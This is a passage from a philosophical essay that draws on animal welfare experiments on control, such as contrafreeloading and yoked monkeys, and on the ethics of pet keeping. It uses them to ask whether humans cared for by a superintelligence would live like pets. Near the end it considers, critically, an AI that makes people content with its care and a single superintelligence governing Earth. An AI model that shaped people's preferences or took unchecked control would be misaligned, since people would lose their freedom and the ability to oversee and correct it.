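Neither offers a way to weigh freedom against other goods. Animal research can help with part of the problem, because it has tested how much control affects welfare.

### Do animals want to work for their food?

Many animals will work for some of their food even when identical food is freely available. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading and have observed it in rats, pigs, giraffes, grey parrots and Siamese fighting fish. One explanation is that animals that search for food learn where to find more if the free supply runs out. Another, described in *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task*, is that animals need to control their surroundings and find success rewarding in itself.

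Dogs and cats are less keen to work for food when they can get it freely. For *Domestic pet dogs do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) had 38 owners divide their dog's meals equally between an open tray and a snuffle mat, which hides food among strips of fabric. Over ten meals, 30 dogs went to the mat first at least once, but only one did so often enough to show a preference for it, and 22 clearly preferred the tray. Dogs whose owners rated them as fatter chose the mat more often, perhaps because they were less hungry.

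Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, ran a similar test, offering 17 indoor cats food in a puzzle feeder and on a tray. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. So not every animal prefers to work for its food, though a cat that ignores a puzzle may still care whether it can leave the room.

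### Pressing the lever or just getting the treat

To separate the effects of control from those of the good things it brings, researchers study animals in pairs. One animal, called the master, controls what both receive and when, while the other, called the yoked animal, has no control.

*Control and Early Socioemotional Development* (Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux, 1986) describes an experiment in which 20 infant rhesus monkeys were raised in five groups of four. Monkeys in two "master" groups could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. In two "yoked" groups the devices did nothing, and treats arrived whenever a monkey in a master group earned them. The fifth group lived in an ordinary laboratory cage without the devices or the extra treats.

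Some months later, the masters were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys were, and they explored an unfamiliar playroom more. They also coped better with separation from their companions, but only when they could do something about it. On most measures, the yoked monkeys did no better than those in the ordinary cage, so treats they couldn't control seem to have done little for them. The experiment was small, and monkeys in a group affect one another. A later study of 12 infants, *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006), found no difference in baseline cortisol between masters and yoked monkeys.

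Buchanan-Smith and Badihi (2012), in *The psychology of control*, let twelve pairs of marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, switch on an extra light that also gave off heat. Another twelve pairs got the same light without controlling it, and twelve got no extra light. The light itself improved the animals' welfare, judging by their activity and scent marking, but control over it made a bigger difference.

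Animals may also value choices that bring them nothing extra. In experiments reviewed by Englund and Cronin (2023) in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, monkeys preferred choosing the order of their computer tasks to having the computer set it, even when the computer would have used the order they usually chose. Capuchin monkeys sometimes picked an option they liked less because it would disappear from the screen if they kept ignoring it.

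The same review describes polar bears that paced less and played more when they could go into their private dens, although they spent only 2% more of their time there. Englund and Cronin suggest that having the choice helped the bears more than the dens did. That may be right, but a few extra minutes in a den might also matter a lot to a bear, because time is a poor measure of value. Mink in another study spent far more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths, yet they worked much harder to reach the baths, and only losing the baths raised their cortisol.

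### Four levels of agency

Špinka (2019), in *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, explains why control might matter so much. He defines agency as engagement with the world that comes from the animal's own motivation, and he distinguishes four levels:

- **Passive or reactive:** the animal rests, or responds to events such as a loud noise.
- **Action-driven:** it goes after something it wants now, such as food or a mate.
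- **Competence-building:** it explores, plays and learns skills it may need later.
- **Aspirational:** it pursues long-term goals in the light of its own past, which people do far more than other animals.

Špinka thinks agency helps animals in three ways. Animals often enjoy exercising it, and doing so makes them better at getting what they want later. It may also give them a richer awareness of themselves, though he treats this as the most speculative benefit. More agency isn't always better, since a hibernating animal does best by doing nothing. He also warns that an animal raised in stimulating surroundings may cope badly with a later move to a barren place.

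This research raises a serious problem for care that consists only of providing things. A superintelligence that met every need before people noticed it would put them in the same position as the yoked monkeys. The loss could be greater for people because many of their goals take years, and someone who wants to build a boat does not want to be given a finished one.

### Who can unplug the lever?

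The experiments give Sparrow less support than they seem to. Mineka's team could have disconnected the masters' devices at any time, so by Pettit's definition the researchers dominated the masters as completely as they dominated the yoked monkeys. Yet the masters did better, because they benefited from control they had only as long as the researchers allowed it, which Pettit does not count as freedom.

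A caretaker could therefore accept all of this research and simply add control to the things it supplies, such as food and medicine. *Updating the Five Provisions* says that a choice is genuine only if the animal's actions make a real difference to what happens, but it doesn't say that the animal must be able to stop its keeper from taking the choice away.

However, people, probably unlike monkeys, can understand who holds power over them. A tenant whose landlord lets her decorate as she likes, but could evict her tomorrow, may never put up shelves. Worrying about such power lowers welfare, and it most harms the long-term plans at the top of Špinka's scale. His warning about barren places also gives people a reason to want control that nobody can take away.

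A caretaker that never made mistakes would not withdraw its care, and people might learn over many decades to trust it. The only part of Sparrow's objection left would then be that they still lived by the caretaker's permission. That may matter a great deal to them, but animal experiments can't measure how much.

### Should people stop keeping pets?

Philosophers disagree in much the same way about whether people should keep pets at all. Gary Francione, an American law professor, wants to end all human use of animals. In Abolitionist Approach's *Pets*, he argues that even if the law stopped treating dogs and cats as property and gave them a status closer to that of children, it would be wrong to produce more of them. They would still depend on people for everything important in their lives, including when they eat and whether they get any affection. He would care for the animals that already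 exist.

LSE's *Pets and power* (2025) also objects to owners' power itself. It cites the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argues that vulnerability is especially dangerous when the stronger party has discretion over whether to provide what the weaker one needs. Pet owners have this discretion.

Ending pet keeping would also mean overruling animals. In *The Ethics of Keeping Pets*, Pepper accepts that owners would have to stop their pets from breeding if the young could survive only with people. She thinks this interference is justified because it would end the deliberate creation of permanently dependent beings. But the pets would gain little from that, so respect for their freedom is an odd reason to adopt the policy. Pepper could reply that the policy would prevent far more domination than it involves.

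Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend a different solution in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argue that people brought domesticated animals into human society and now owe them citizenship. These animals would have a right to live among people, their interests would count as part of the public good, and they would help shape the rules they live under. A dog can't vote, but people who know it well can interpret what it wants and speak for it, as others do for some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't think dependence is degrading, since everyone depends on others for much of their life. They would change how people respond to dependent animals rather than let domesticated species die out.

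Citizenship would give an animal something closer to the check that Sparrow wants, because the state could overrule the owner. But humans would still do all the interpreting. Owners often misread their own dogs, and a dog could not dismiss a bad interpreter.

Defenders of responsible ownership think that an owner's power is acceptable if the owner uses it well. In *Animal Rights* (2002), David DeGrazia argues that the owner must meet the animal's basic physical and psychological needs and give it a life at least as good as it would probably have in the wild. Like the comparison with street dogs, the second condition is easy to meet, especially for a pug, which would not survive long in the wild. Neither condition protects the animal from an owner who stops caring, so in practice this view relies on animal welfare laws and inspectors.

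For dogs, the case for good ownership with outside checks seems stronger than the case for abolishing ownership. A dog doesn't know that its life depends on human permission, so if it has company, things to do and some choice about its day, it is hard to say what it still lacks. But many dogs are content partly because people bred them to be.

### What if the dependent was bred to like it?

Francione treats this contentment as part of the problem. LSE's *Pets and Dependency* explains his view that domesticated animals are more docile and trusting than their wild ancestors, which suits them to life with people and also makes them dependent. He does not think a dog wagging its tail at its owner justifies the system that produced the dog.

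Someone who defends ownership on the basis of how animals feel would naturally take a dog's wishes as they are. If the dog loves company and dislikes being alone in the woods, a good owner gives it company. But a powerful caretaker could also meet this standard by creating dependents who want very little, such as by breeding an animal that likes small cages instead of building a bigger one.

Breeding may already have weakened some animals' liking for work. Rothkoff and colleagues cite studies in which White Leghorn hens, bred to lay eggs, worked less for food and explored less than red jungle fowl, their wild ancestors. Training matters too, since animals with more experience of a task tend to work more at it when free food is available. So a choice experiment can show what an animal wants now, but not whether it was fair to breed and train the animal that way.

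Donaldson and Kymlicka's approach suggests a better answer. Children's preferences also come partly from genes and upbringing they didn't choose, and we don't dismiss an adult's love of music because her parents made her practise the piano. It matters more whether she can now try other things and change her life if she prefers them. A dog's love of people passes a modest version of this test if the dog can go and lie in another room, and usually comes back.

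Some bred preferences harm the animal that has them. A Labrador's appetite makes it fat, though its liking for company mostly does it good. We should be more suspicious of a preference that suits whoever created it, but the creator's gain doesn't prove that the animal has lost out. Breeding dogs to be placid makes them easier to sell and keep, and may also spare them a good deal of fear. We should be suspicious in the same way of an AI that made people more content with its care.

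### A cat flap and a lizard's tank

In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) compares possible human lives under AI with the lives of five kinds of pet. He begins with his own dogs, who eat well, play and never have to hunt. He suggests that wolves became dogs by lingering near campfires for warmth and scraps, and asks where the campfires of AI are now.

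His comparison helps separate three kinds of control. Exit is the ability to leave the arrangement. Refusal is the ability to stay but turn down a particular treatment or activity. Choice within limits is the ability to pick among options the caretaker has approved. Jones explicitly gives exit and refusal only to the cat, so most of the other entries in the last three columns are inferences from his descriptions.

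| Life under AI | What the AI does | Exit | Refusal | Choice within limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | Orders the food, catches illness early and arranges company | Harder as dependence grows | Little | Shrinks over time |
| Cat | Helps without supervising | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reptile | Designs surroundings with some areas of freedom | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Bird | Keeps people safe in a system too rigid for their abilities | No | Little | Little |
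| Fish | Engineers the whole environment | No | No | Little |

Jones is especially concerned about technology for older people, such as home sensors that detect falls and learn a person's routine. A woman who can decide which rooms have sensors has choice within limits. If she can switch them off for a weekend, she has refusal, and if she can drop the scheme and still get help from her family, she has exit. Jones's team at Swansea University designed an alternative with older people. It gives the data back to the people who live in the home, as heatmaps, objects or AI-generated stories, so that they can make sense of their own lives.

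Zoo researchers have begun to count refusal as a form of control. *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* notes that a chimpanzee also exercises agency when it decides not to take part in training. But *Welfare Through Competence* recommends offering animals only choices that are likely to help and not harm them. This is sensible for a dog that would eat chocolate, but applied to human adults it would rule out much of what they value, including mountaineering.

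Even Jones's cat is not free in Pettit's sense, because its owner can lock the flap. Its position is still much better than the reptile's, because it may move in with a neighbour if its owner treats it badly. Being able to leave limits a caretaker's power only if there is somewhere tolerable to go. People might have somewhere to go if several AIs looked after different communities, but not if a single superintelligence were in charge of the whole Earth.

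People could still refuse care under a single superintelligence, and being able to refuse may matter more to most people than being able to leave. A patient who turns down an operation rarely wants to leave the health service. For competent adults, being overruled about their own bodies and plans is usually bad in itself, so a caretaker that made no mistakes about human welfare would let them refuse a great deal. Sparrow would object that the caretaker could still change its mind. In response, a superintelligence might try to build a check on itself that it could not remove, and it might design one better than people could, but people would have to trust its assurance that the check worked.
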